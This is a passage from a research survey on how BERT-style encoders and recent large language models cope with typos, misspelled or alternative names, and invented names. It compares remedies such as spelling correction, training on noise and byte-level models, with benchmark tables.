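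The extra training brought modest gains. With database names, exact match on SearchQA rose from 57.9 to 59.3, a small part of the original 15-point drop. With random strings, TriviaQA rose from 51.9 to 55.5. These scores are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.7 points after the extra training, so both gains are uncertain. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their improvements were not statistically significant. On SQuAD, where the original drop was small, the score on the original questions fell from 86.8 to 86.0.

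Comparing the result with SpanBERT itself may understate the benefit of hiding names, though. Continuing the pretraining for the same number of steps but hiding ordinary word pieces lowered the TriviaQA score with random strings to 48.1. The extra training itself seems to do some harm here, and hiding names more than made up for it.

The largest gains come from Ghaddar and colleagues, who built NRB, the collection of sentences in which "Obama" is a Japanese city. They tried three changes to the fine-tuning of the larger BERT:

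- blanking, which adds copies of training sentences with a blank marker in place of the name, so that only the context can reveal the type
- freezing, which leaves the lower half of the network as pretraining made it, to preserve its habit of predicting words from context
- noise, which adds misleading vectors to the names.

To add the noise, a program draws a false type for about 80% of the eligible names in each pass through the data, such as "person" for New York. It then adds a vector that stands for "place turned into person" to the name's input vectors. Training adjusts this vector so that an extra output layer can recover the false type from it, while the main output is still trained to predict "place". Because the name now carries false information, the neighbouring words become the more reliable guide. A name is eligible only if three ordinary words come directly before or after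 it, since otherwise the model might have no other evidence to use.

| Fine-tuning | CoNLL-2003 test | NRB | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8 | 75.6 | 98.6 |
| Blanking | 92.9 | 82.9 | 98.4 |
| Freezing | 92.7 | 83.1 | 98.4 |
| Noise | 92.7 | 86.1 | 98.3 |
| All three | 92.8 | 89.7 | 97.9 |

Together the three changes removed more than half of the shortfall on NRB and altered fewer than 20 decisions on the ordinary test set. The small drop on the control set is expected, because its sentences use the name in its usual sense and offer little context, so relying on the name is correct there. In seven other languages, the same combination raised NRB scores by 3 to 10 points and lowered scores on the ordinary tests by 0.6 to 1.5.

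The training resembles the test, since both concentrate on names whose surrounding words are informative. But Ghaddar and colleagues never used NRB to train or tune the model, and the remedy also helped on their cruder test with shuffled names, raising F1 from 25.5 to 38.6. They didn't try it on unfamiliar names, such as the Vietnamese ones that BERT tends to miss. It seems likely to help somewhat, but a model trained to rely less on familiar names won't necessarily recognise names it has rarely seen.

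### Correcting the text first

The oldest approach to misspellings is to correct the text before it reaches the model. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) puts a small neural network in front of BERT to process the sentence and predict the intended form of each word. The network's input for each word is the first letter, the last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, and its output is one of the 10,000 most useful words for the task.

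Pruthi and colleagues compared three ways to handle a word the recogniser can't identify: leave it as it is, pass it to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, or replace it with the neutral word "a". They tested all three on film reviews against a worst-case search that could change one or two letters per sentence, but never the first or last letter of a word. The table gives BERT's accuracy.

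| Protection | No typos | One letter changed | Two letters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on random typos | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Training on successful attacks | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, unknown words left alone | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, larger one for unknown words | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

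The version that falls back on "a" protected BERT best, even though it corrected words less accurately than the version with the larger recogniser. With random typos in nearly every longer word, it got 10.6% of words wrong, compared with 6.9% for the larger recogniser. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, which they measured by making every possible typo in a word and counting how many different inputs reached BERT. About 30% of the typos produce a new input if the recogniser leaves unknown words alone, compared with 15% with the larger recogniser and 11% with the fallback to "a". An attacker who can produce fewer distinct inputs has fewer chances to find a harmful one. Swapping letters inside a word doesn't produce a new input, because the counts of the inner letters stay the same. Accuracy under swaps was 88.3%, the same as on clean text.

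The recogniser is tiny next to BERT, so it adds little computation, and one trained on general text can serve several tasks. But the protection depends on how much the attacker may change. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, allowed one typo in every word. Under that rule, "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants. They searched only a tiny part of them, and averaged the results over six GLUE tasks:

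| System | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1 | 12.2 |
| Word recogniser and BERT | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| Robust encoding and BERT | 76.1 | 71.3 |

The last row shows Jones and colleagues' own remedy. One typo can come from several words, as "aut" can come from "at" or "aunt". Their method sorts the 100,000 most frequent words into groups that share typos, then replaces every word, correct or not, with the most frequent member of its group. Putting all words in one group would stop typos from affecting BERT, but BERT would also learn nothing. Typos would often land in the wrong group if each word had its own. The method chooses groups with a formula that balances these two problems.

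Most sentences then have only a handful of possible encoded forms, few enough to try them all. So 71.3% is the true worst-case accuracy for this kind of typo, whereas 35.3% is only the lowest accuracy that one limited search found, and a better search would lower it. The guarantee reduces clean accuracy by 10 points on average, and by more than 15 on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Someone who runs a spam filter might accept that loss, but for a service whose users make ordinary typos, the encoding would reduce accuracy more than the typos do.

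Spelling correction can also change names that were spelled correctly. On 200 sentence pairs from the paraphrase task, Pruthi and colleagues found that the recogniser that falls back on "a" lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text from 89.0% to 84.0% because it altered such names. Leaving unknown words alone avoided this loss and gave almost as much protection. Accuracy after two changed letters was 81.5%, compared with 82.5% for the "a" fallback. The encoding that Jones and colleagues use carries the same risk. It replaces a rare name outside its vocabulary with a blank marker or, if the name is one letter away from a common word, with that word's group. For example, if "Tobey" were missing from the vocabulary, the program would put it in the group for "Toby".

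Sperduti and Moreo say that spelling correction assumes each word has a single standard spelling, although "labor" and "labour" are both correct. They also say it can erase dialect that a translator would want to keep.

### Training on misspelled text

Training on random typos raised BERT's accuracy against a worst-case search only from 6.6% to 12.2% in one of the experiments above, and lowered it in the other. This training works much better against errors that people make by accident.

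Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, trained translation systems that read words letter by letter. During training, a program left 60% of the words alone and gave each of the others one random error, which was equally likely to be a missing letter, an extra letter, a wrong letter or a swap. It drew new errors in every pass, so the training set didn't grow. For the test, they inserted real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and, for Czech, from corrected essays. The BLEU scores for German to English were:

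| Words misspelled | Trained on clean text | Trained on random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.20 | 33.53 |
| 2.4% | 32.73 | 32.95 |
| 9.7% | 27.93 | 31.32 |
| 39.4% | 12.49 | 23.34 |

At the highest error rate, the training recovered half of the performance lost to misspellings, but about a fifth for Czech. On clean text, scores fell by 0.67 points for German and 0.39 for Czech, and rose by 0.33 for French. German begins to benefit when roughly 2% of the words are misspelled, so the training isn't worth using for carefully edited text.

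This contradicts Belinkov and Bisk, who concluded that artificial noise doesn't prepare a system for natural errors. Karpukhin and colleagues trace the disagreement to the kinds of noise used. The earlier experiment used swaps and wrong letters but no missing or extra ones. When Karpukhin and colleagues' own training mixture had no missing letters, the German score at the highest error rate dropped from 23.34 to 14.96. Leaving out swaps barely changed the score. Training on wrong letters alone gave 11.99, slightly worse than training without noise.

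They suggest that missing and extra letters matter because they change the distances between the remaining letters. A simpler reason may be that people often leave letters out. Omissions made up about a third of the German errors that Belinkov and Bisk examined. Artificial noise seems to help to the extent that it includes the errors people make.

Training on single-letter errors didn't help with Reddit posts. The score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. These posts contain fewer misspellings than one might think. They differ from edited text mainly in new words, names, emoticons and deliberate short forms like "catho" for "catholique", which a system can't learn from single-letter errors.

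### When does training on noise beat correction?

Náplava and colleagues compared the two remedies. In the first, they trained each system on a mixture of clean text and text with artificial errors, in the proportions found in real corrected writing, without increasing the number of training steps. In the second, they left the system unchanged and used a separate grammar-correction model to correct its input.

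As predicted, correcting errors worked better for grammatical analysis and entity recognition, and training on noisy text worked better for translation. The proposed explanation is that a task with little labelled data allows only a few training passes before the model starts to memorise, too few to learn both the task and the errors. A translation system has enough data and a large enough network to learn both, and it avoids the false alarms of a separate corrector. This is plausible, but the three tasks differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish it. A better test would be to shrink the translation system's training data and see whether correction starts to work better.

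For translation they could also use real errors. They collected 2,223 Czech sentences that people had typed into an online translation service, along with versions corrected by hand. The BLEU scores were:

| System | Sentences as typed | Corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean text | 43.3 | 50.9 |
| Trained on noise | 47.0 | 50.5 |
| Automatic correction, then the clean system | 44.1 | 50.4 |

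The users' errors lowered the clean system's score by 7.6 points. Training on artificial noise recovered 3.7 of those points, about half, but lowered the score on the corrected sentences by 0.4. This is the strongest evidence that artificial noise can prepare a system for natural errors, because the errors in the test were the users' own. Automatic correction recovered only 0.8 points. Correction by hand would have recovered all 7.6, so the weakness lies in the corrector, and a better one might outperform training on noise.

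On artificially noised text, both remedies began to help more than they hurt at an error rate somewhere below 5% of words, depending on the task. Essays by native English-speaking students have about that rate, so the remedies would help these students little. For grammatical analysis, the best amount of noise in training was close to the amount in the test, so it helps to know how often users make errors. Training on noise also takes less computation in use than a corrector, which adds a second neural network that has to process every sentence.

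These results are consistent with the failures against worst-case searches, because training on random errors teaches a model to handle typical errors, while a search looks for the untypical ones that remain. Sperduti and Moreo also warn that training on noise can't cover all the ways to misspell a word and tends to over-represent some kinds of error. Writing habits also change, so the training data goes out of date.

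### Reading letters or bytes

The remaining option is to replace subwords, for example with bytes. *ByT5* (2021) compares a model of the same name, which takes bytes as input, with mT5, which has the same number of parameters but takes subwords. Both models generate their answers as text, so neither is a BERT-style model.

In one test, which covers many languages, models identify how two sentences are related in meaning. The table shows accuracy for versions with 1.23 billion parameters, first with noise only in the test data and then with noise in the training data too.

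| Noise | mT5, noise in test only | ByT5, noise in test only | mT5, noise in both | ByT5, noise in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 79.7 | – | – |
| 10% of letters missing | 62.8 | 68.3 | 70.9 | 71.5 |
| Letters repeated | 68.8 | 73.8 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| Random capitals | 61.9 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 78.2 |

ByT5, which reads bytes, scores 1.4 points below the subword model mT5 on clean text but above it under every kind of noise. With missing letters, though, training mT5 on noise helped more than switching to bytes, by 8.1 points against 5.5, and the two models were nearly level once both had trained on noise. For this kind of error, noise training therefore gives a subword model most of the benefit of reading bytes without the switch. But random capitals split a word into pieces that a subword model has hardly ever seen, and training on them made mT5 worse.

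Reading bytes is slow because the input becomes several times longer. On this task, the two smallest versions of ByT5 processed 6.4 and 7.5 times fewer examples per second than their subword counterparts, the mT5 models, and 3.7 and 3.9 times fewer when summarising news stories. Pretraining took about 20% more operations per sequence, but a sequence of 1,024 bytes holds much less text than one of 1,024 subwords. On GLUE, the smallest ByT5 beat mT5 by 5 points, probably because most of a small subword model's parameters are used for its vocabulary. From the middle size upwards, ByT5 was 0.6 to 0.8 points behind.

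CharacterBERT, a model by El Boukkouri and colleagues, avoids the long inputs by building a single vector for each word from its letters. It applies filters that cover one to seven letters at a time, keeps the strongest response of each filter, and combines these responses into the vector. The rest of the model is an ordinary BERT. Even a rare word therefore takes up only one position, whereas BERT's vocabulary splits "choledocholithiasis", the medical term for gallstones in the bile duct, into seven pieces.

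CharacterBERT is about as fast as BERT in use, and faster on some medical texts. Fine-tuning took 19% longer on average. Most of the extra time goes into pretraining, which took 55 hours on 16 graphics processors, compared with 26.5 for a BERT trained on the same text. BERT can use the same table of vectors to read word pieces and to predict hidden ones, but CharacterBERT has no such table, so it has to predict hidden words from a separate list of 100,000.

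The model was not consistently worse on clean text. After further pretraining on medical text, it beat its BERT counterpart by half a point to two points on four of five medical tasks and did worse on the fifth, which had only 600 training examples. With misspellings, its lead grew to about 5 points. That makes it a good choice for someone who is going to pretrain a model anyway. Most users start from a model someone else has pretrained, so for them the practical choice is a corrector or some noisy training data.

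Sperduti and Moreo found that fewer new remedies for misspellings have appeared since large language models arrived. They think this is likely due to the cost of experimenting on such models.

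## Do the large language models of 2025 and 2026 still fail in these ways?

Large language models still fail in these ways, though how badly depends on the model and the test. Typos lowered the scores of almost every model that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and most models also did worse when invented names replaced familiar ones. Much of the evidence comes from open models that are far smaller than the strongest systems and a poor guide to how those systems behave.

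### What changed after BERT

BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words of encyclopedia articles and books, which contain few misspellings. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) puts the Pile, a public collection used to train several open models, at about 300 billion tokens. The newest models are trained on far more. Much of their training text comes from the web, where people misspell words in many ways, so these models have had more training on common misspellings than BERT had.

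The models are also much larger. The open ones in recent tests mostly have 1 to 70 billion parameters, while the larger version of BERT has 340 million.

Large language models are also usually given an instruction, sometimes with a few solved examples, rather than being fine-tuned for each task as BERT-style models are. They write their answers as text and can still use what they learned about famous people in pretraining.

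Models can also copy errors from the question into their answers. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, stray spaces and similar errors to the words of programming problems. Models copied these errors into their programs, as in "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", where the logic may be right but the program can't run. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9%. Each problem gives the first lines of a program for the model to continue, so errors in those lines may have made some programs unusable whatever the model wrote.

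### Typos in eighteen open models

The broadest test of typos is by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. They wrote a program, MulTypo, that imitates typing mistakes on the keyboards of twelve languages:

1. It picks a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, because longer words attract more typos.
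2. It picks a position in the word, favouring the middle and the end.
3. It hits a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops a letter, or swaps two letters. It swaps letters only if a touch typist would use different hands for them.
4. It halves that word's chance of getting another typo and starts again, until the number of typos reaches a chosen share of the number of words.

The program never alters numbers, whether written as digits or words. English speakers judged an average of 10 out of 15 sentences with its typos to be natural, compared with 4.8 out of 15 when the typos were made without regard to keyboard layout.

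Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on text with typos in 10%, 40% or 70% of the words. Only the 10% rate resembles ordinary writing. At that rate, the Qwen models did almost as well at inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) as they did without typos. Their reading comprehension scores fell from just over 50% to about 45%. Mathematics scores fell more at the higher rates, and the Gemma models dropped from about 48% to 33% when 40% of the words had typos.

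Zhao and colleagues conclude that inference is fairly robust and that tasks requiring reasoning are fragile, but the different guessing rates complicate this conclusion. Guessing gets a third of the inference questions right but almost none of the maths problems, so the inference score has less room to fall. As typos rose from 10% to 70% of words, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model dropped from 55.8% to 43.2% on inference and from 53.8% to 38.8% on mathematics. Its lead over guessing therefore shrank by more than half on inference and by just over a quarter on mathematics.

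At first sight, larger models seem to hold up better. The table shows what percentage of its clean score each instruction-tuned model lost at the 10% rate, averaged over tasks and languages.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | about 4% |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

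The larger models' advantage disappears, however, when the loss is measured in points. The smallest Gemma model fell from about 23.8 to 21.5 and the largest from about 61.4 to 59.1, so each lost roughly 2.3 points. Neither measure is quite fair, because a small model that often guesses has fewer correct answers to lose. Tsuji and colleagues avoided this problem by using only questions that each model had answered correctly on clean text. On those questions, larger models kept more of their accuracy but still lost some.

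A high score on clean text also doesn't guarantee robustness. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models at working out what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B had the best clean accuracy, 71.8%, but typos lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as many points as they did for Qwen2.5-7B, its successor of the same size. That comparison is based on 500 requests and one random set of typos. *LANTERN* (2026), which tested mostly small open models, found no clear link between size and robustness. A few models scored slightly higher with typos, probably by chance.

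In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, instruction tuning (extra training that teaches a model to follow requests) raised scores on unaltered text but did not reduce the losses on altered text. Including solved examples in the prompt didn't reduce them either.

The language of the text mattered more. At the 10% rate, the Gemma models' average score rose by 2% in English, presumably by chance, but fell by 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. The Qwen models' average score fell by 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training text and the familiarity of the script, but Russian has plenty of training text.

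### Do human-like typos do less harm?

Models trained on web text should cope better with the mistakes people make than with arbitrary ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this with the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model in four languages, comparing MulTypo's errors with arbitrary letter changes and with real edits from Wikipedia's history.

| Words with errors | Reading: arbitrary | Reading: Wikipedia | Reading: MulTypo | Maths: arbitrary | Maths: Wikipedia | Maths: MulTypo |
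|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.8 | 73.1 | 76.6 | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 63.2 | 63.6 | 64.9 | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 56.2 | 52.7 | 61.9 | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

MulTypo's errors did the least harm in 12 of the 15 comparisons across all five tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen similar typos in pretraining. But the biggest differences are in mathematics, and MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, while it is unclear whether the arbitrary changes did. If they could turn a 15 into a 16, much of the gap has nothing to do with how closely the typos resemble human ones.

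The Wikipedia errors are a better test of the idea because people actually made them, but they support it only weakly. They did less harm than arbitrary changes in 8 of the 15 comparisons, about what chance would produce. The Wikipedia collection also includes edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning, so it probably overstates the harm done by real misspellings.

### Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4

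Commercial models have looked more robust than open ones for some time. Sperduti and Moreo, discussing earlier studies, describe GPT-4 as nearly as resilient to misspellings as people are. Some tests of newer commercial models don't fit that description.

Romanou and colleagues put typos into six sets of multiple-choice questions, including school science, logic and graduate-level problems. They gave each word a 50% chance of typos, which is a severe setting, but left equations unchanged. They used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions with typos or with missing, merged or split words, and it flagged only five as having lost information needed for the answer. Its judgments matched those of human experts 94% of the time.

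| Model | Clean | With typos | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 64.7 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 70.0 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 66.4 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 66.4 | 58.9 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 43.5 | 34.2 | 9.3 |

Claude Opus 4.5 lost the least, 4.3 points, which is a small drop for text in which about half the words have errors. GPT-5 lost as much as an open model with 4 billion parameters, but it was running with minimal reasoning. It also lost about five points when GPT-4o only reworded the questions, while Claude lost at most 0.4. GPT-5 in this mode was therefore sensitive to almost any change, so its loss is weak evidence about misspellings in particular.

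Oddly, Qwen3-32B beats Claude Opus 4.5 on clean text, which may be partly due to how the scoring program extracted answers. A separate analysis left out answers the program couldn't extract and pooled all the questions instead of averaging over the six sets. In that analysis, Claude scored 92.0% on clean text and lost an average of 2.8 points to typos, missing small words and extra spaces.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported larger losses from much lighter noise, with one wrong or swapped letter in 10% of the words. The four tasks were answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), answering questions about everyday physical knowledge (PIQA), choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) and solving maths word problems (GSM8K). The table shows average accuracy.

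| Model | Clean | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 |

These losses are hard to reconcile with the other two studies. With typos in 30% of the words, the Qwen3.5 model got 49% on PIQA, where guessing gives 50%. Zhao and colleagues' Gemma model is half the size, yet it still got 62% of the reading questions right with typos in 70% of the words. Zhao and colleagues kept typos out of the instructions, but it is unclear whether Zhu and colleagues did. If a typo could change the letter that labels an option, a model might choose the right option and still be marked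 wrong. Until someone explains the gap, the GPT-5.4 figures are better evidence that typos hurt the model than of how much they hurt it.

By the end of 2026, newer systems had replaced all these commercial models. OpenAI, for one, had moved on to GPT-6.

### When the typo lands on a number

GPT-5.4 without reasoning solved 97 of 100 maths problems on clean text, 93 with neighbouring-key typos and 82 with swapped letters. Swaps may lower the score more because they can also alter numbers. If 15 becomes 51, the answer changes, and a model that correctly solves the altered problem gets no credit.

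Zhu and colleagues took problems that four open models had solved on clean text and tested each model again with swaps added. The models got 77% wrong when a swap hit a number and 33% wrong when it didn't. The researchers point out that nobody could recover the original quantity from the altered text, since a changed number is still a number. Such errors reflect flaws in the test set, and they account for some of GPT-5.4's 15-point drop. But typos in ordinary words also caused many errors, at least in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

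A related experiment added an irrelevant sentence to maths problems. Typos in the relevant part lowered the four models' scores by 21.0 points, while equally heavy typos in the irrelevant sentence lowered them by 2.5. A careful reader would show the same pattern if the typos made the relevant part hard to decipher.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to the unfamiliar subwords that typos create. To test this, they gave Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) maths problems with different kinds of error. It solved 95% of the clean problems, 79% of those with swapped characters and 91% of those with the errors a scanner makes when it converts print to text, even though the scanning errors broke words into more pieces. They explain this by saying that the pieces from scanning errors are familiar. A simpler possibility is that the swaps may have changed the numbers in some problems. Swapping two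 digits produces a different number with no sign of an error, whereas a scanner typically confuses characters that look alike, such as 0 and O, and a reader can usually still tell which number is meant. Repeating the comparison with the numbers left intact would show which explanation is right.

### Reasoning and correction

High reasoning seemed to make GPT-5.4 more vulnerable to typos, although writing out its reasoning might have helped it notice and correct them. The model lost 14.7 points to neighbouring-key typos with high reasoning and 9.3 without it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage, but they used only 100 questions per task, or 400 in all, so a gap of five points between the two losses could be chance.

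Other results suggest that reasoning makes little difference either way. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.4 points when Romanou and colleagues asked it to reason step by step and 2.8 when they didn't. GPT-4o improved from 42% to 90% on clean maths problems when it wrote out its steps, but with swapped letters it reached only 70%. Zhao and colleagues also tried competition mathematics, which requires long chains of reasoning, and the Qwen3 models generally did worse as the typo rate rose.

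Correcting the text first is no more reliable. Zhu and colleagues ran a spell checker on the text before giving it to Llama 3.1. This recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key typos on passage questions, but slightly lowered accuracy when letters were swapped. When they asked Llama 3.1 to correct the text instead, it rewrote passages so freely that accuracy on those questions fell from 73% to 13%. A larger model, Llama 3.3, restored the full score on passages with neighbouring-key typos, but its corrections made no difference in the other three conditions. Each condition had 100 questions.

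### Newer encoders

ModernBERT, released in December 2024, is one of BERT's successors and, like BERT, is a type of model called an encoder. How well it handles typos is an open question. The closest evidence comes from *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026), which tested eight encoders alongside text-generating models.

When Tao and colleagues deleted whole words, models with very different designs got worse at nearly the same rate, but when they changed single letters, the models behaved very differently. They attribute this to how models split text into subwords, since one wrong letter disturbs the sequence of subwords more than a missing word does. Altıntaş and colleagues similarly report that, among their fourteen text-generating models, tokenizers that keep whole words as single entries tended to be more vulnerable to one-letter errors than those that use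 smaller pieces.

The encoders' training also mattered. Tao and colleagues briefly trained all eight with contrastive learning, which teaches a model to produce similar vectors for texts that belong together. After this training, the encoders' scores declined along a common curve. The researchers also report that adding noise to this training can make a model robust to the same kind of noise. If this holds for newer encoders, how someone adapts ModernBERT to a task may matter as much as the model itself.

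### One fact under several names

Nishida and colleagues changed only the name a question uses for a person or thing, so the correct answer stays the same. Their dataset, RedirectQA, takes alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, such as the one that sends a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. It has 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of questions. In each pair, one question uses the article's title and the other uses an alternative name. The questions come without a passage, so a model has to answer from memory.

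The examples come from Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023. It correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back, it answered "actor". It correctly identified Stan Coveleski as a baseball player but called "Stan Covaleski" an actor. It gave J. M. Coetzee's birthplace correctly with and without the full stops in his initials. Sometimes the alternative name worked better. The model named the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one for "Pepillo II", the name he played under.

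Nishida and colleagues tested 13 models on these questions. Ten were open research models from the Pythia, OpenSciRef and OLMo 2 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. The other three were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 30 billion, and GPT-4o-mini from 2024. They called a pair consistent if the model got both questions right or both wrong.

| Kind of alternative name | Example | Pairs | Consistency |
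|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling variants | Nicolas Sarközy | 4,928 | highest |
| Common errors | Christian Ronaldo | 2,884 | usually in between |
| Other names and abbreviations | Stevland Hardaway Judkins (Stevie Wonder) | 8,667 | lowest |

Abbreviations such as NYT were especially hard for the models. Longer versions of a name were easier, perhaps because they share words with the usual name. Within a model family, larger models were often more consistent, but no model was fully consistent.

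These models usually handled misspelled names better than unfamiliar ones. We would expect roughly the same of a person, since somebody who knows Stevie Wonder will understand "Stevie Wunder" but may never have heard his birth name. An error on "Jack Back" may only show that the model hadn't learned the pseudonym. Errors on misspelled names are clearer failures, because the model had just shown that it had learned the fact.

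Nishida and colleagues also counted how often each name occurs in the training text of the ten research models. Accuracy rose with how often an entity appeared under all its names, even after they controlled for the name in the question. The correlations were small, between 0.06 and 0.15 over all the questions, but positive in all ten models. A model that stored separate facts for each name would not show this pattern, so some of what a model learns about an entity under one name is available under another.

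### Invented players

*Moneyball with LLMs* (Upadhyay, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) tests name substitution in the strict sense, with invented people in place of real ones. The models had to turn commentary on a match into a table of each player's statistics. A second version of each match replaced the players' names with invented ones such as "Lionel Cristiano", and a third used placeholders such as "player1". The table below shows the percentage of cells the models filled in correctly.

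| Model | Basketball: real / invented / placeholder | Cricket batsmen: real / invented / placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 / 41 / 35 | 52 / 58 / 53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47 / 29 / 29 | 53 / 43 / 41 |
| Llama 3.3 | 30 / 27 / 22 | 39 / 38 / 34 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 31 / 21 / 22 | 34 / 34 / 30 |

Changing the players' names in basketball commentary shouldn't affect how many points each player is credited with, but it lowered Gemini's performance by 21 points and GPT-4.1's by 18. These drops are much larger than the average losses BERT suffered from random names in tasks such as coreference resolution, although the basketball task is also much harder because it involves a table of about 24 players.

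The basketball score with real names may overstate how well a model reads the commentary. The correct answers come from the official box scores, and Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that the commentary alone doesn't determine every statistic. With real names, a model could fill the gaps with facts from its training data, such as a star's usual number of rebounds. BERT's score on TriviaQA may have overstated its reading ability for the same reason.

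The cricket tables for shortened matches come from the commentary itself, so guesses of this kind should matter less there. With invented names, Llama and Qwen scored about the same, GPT-4.1 scored ten points lower and Gemini scored six points higher. GPT-4.1's drop may be related to memory, since it also scored about 12 points lower on matches from 2025, after its training data ends, than on older ones. Gemini did slightly better on the newer matches. However, the older and newer commentaries may differ in difficulty, and the invented name "Lionel Cristiano" isn't neutral, because it combines the names of two of the most famous footballers in the world.

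### Renamed characters

*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models in a renaming test. Its questions are about *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama in which courtiers insult each other politely. In one scene, a consort congratulates a pregnant rival on conceiving within days, hinting that the child may not be the emperor's. A model reads the scene and answers a multiple-choice question about what the speaker really means, what a listener privately concludes, or whether the politeness is genuine.

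Kang and colleagues replaced the characters' names throughout the scenes, questions and answer options, but kept everyone's rank, relationships and lines. They did this twice, with a different set of names each time. Programs and two other language models checked the results, and the researchers dropped 17 questions that had unresolved problems or depended on a name, which left 508. All models ran with reasoning switched off.

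| Model | Original names | First new set | Second new set | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36.2 | 32.1 | 32.9 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the drama | 63.4 | 64.2 | 64.0 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.8 | 56.7 | 59.8 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.5 | 52.4 | 53.0 | −3.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.9 | 58.1 | 58.3 | −9.7 |

With 508 questions, a loss of three or four points could be partly chance, although all four models without special training lost points under both sets of names. Qwen3.8-Max's loss of nearly ten points is too large and too consistent to be explained by chance. It led DeepSeek V4 Pro by six points with the original names, but the two were level with new names.

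The most likely reason is that Qwen3.8-Max learned the plot of this famous drama from scripts and discussions, so it can use a character's name to recall who is plotting against whom. Changing the names removes this help. Kang and colleagues' own model, a Qwen3-8B that they trained to interpret this kind of dialogue, did no worse when the names changed, even though its training examples came from the same drama. Its training evidently did not depend on the characters' names.

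GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on the full benchmark, 73.5%, but Kang and colleagues did not include it in the renaming test.

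## Do these failures show that the models cannot read?

A person who understands a news report can still follow it if the ambassador in it has a different name. A model that loses track of him isn't necessarily failing to read at all. Rogers and colleagues drew a similar conclusion, that BERT doesn't form a generic idea of named entities, but it needs better support than the 85% figure they relied on, which came from a search over fifty names.

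### The case against the models

A stronger argument is that BERT's answers sometimes change when the meaning hasn't, and sometimes stay the same when it has. As an example of the second failure, Rogers and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ettinger, in which BERT's predictions didn't change after she shuffled the words of a sentence, cut it short, or removed its subject and object. A system whose answers followed the meaning would make neither mistake, but one that relied on clues that usually accompany the right answer, such as a familiar name, could make both and still do well on an ordinary test.

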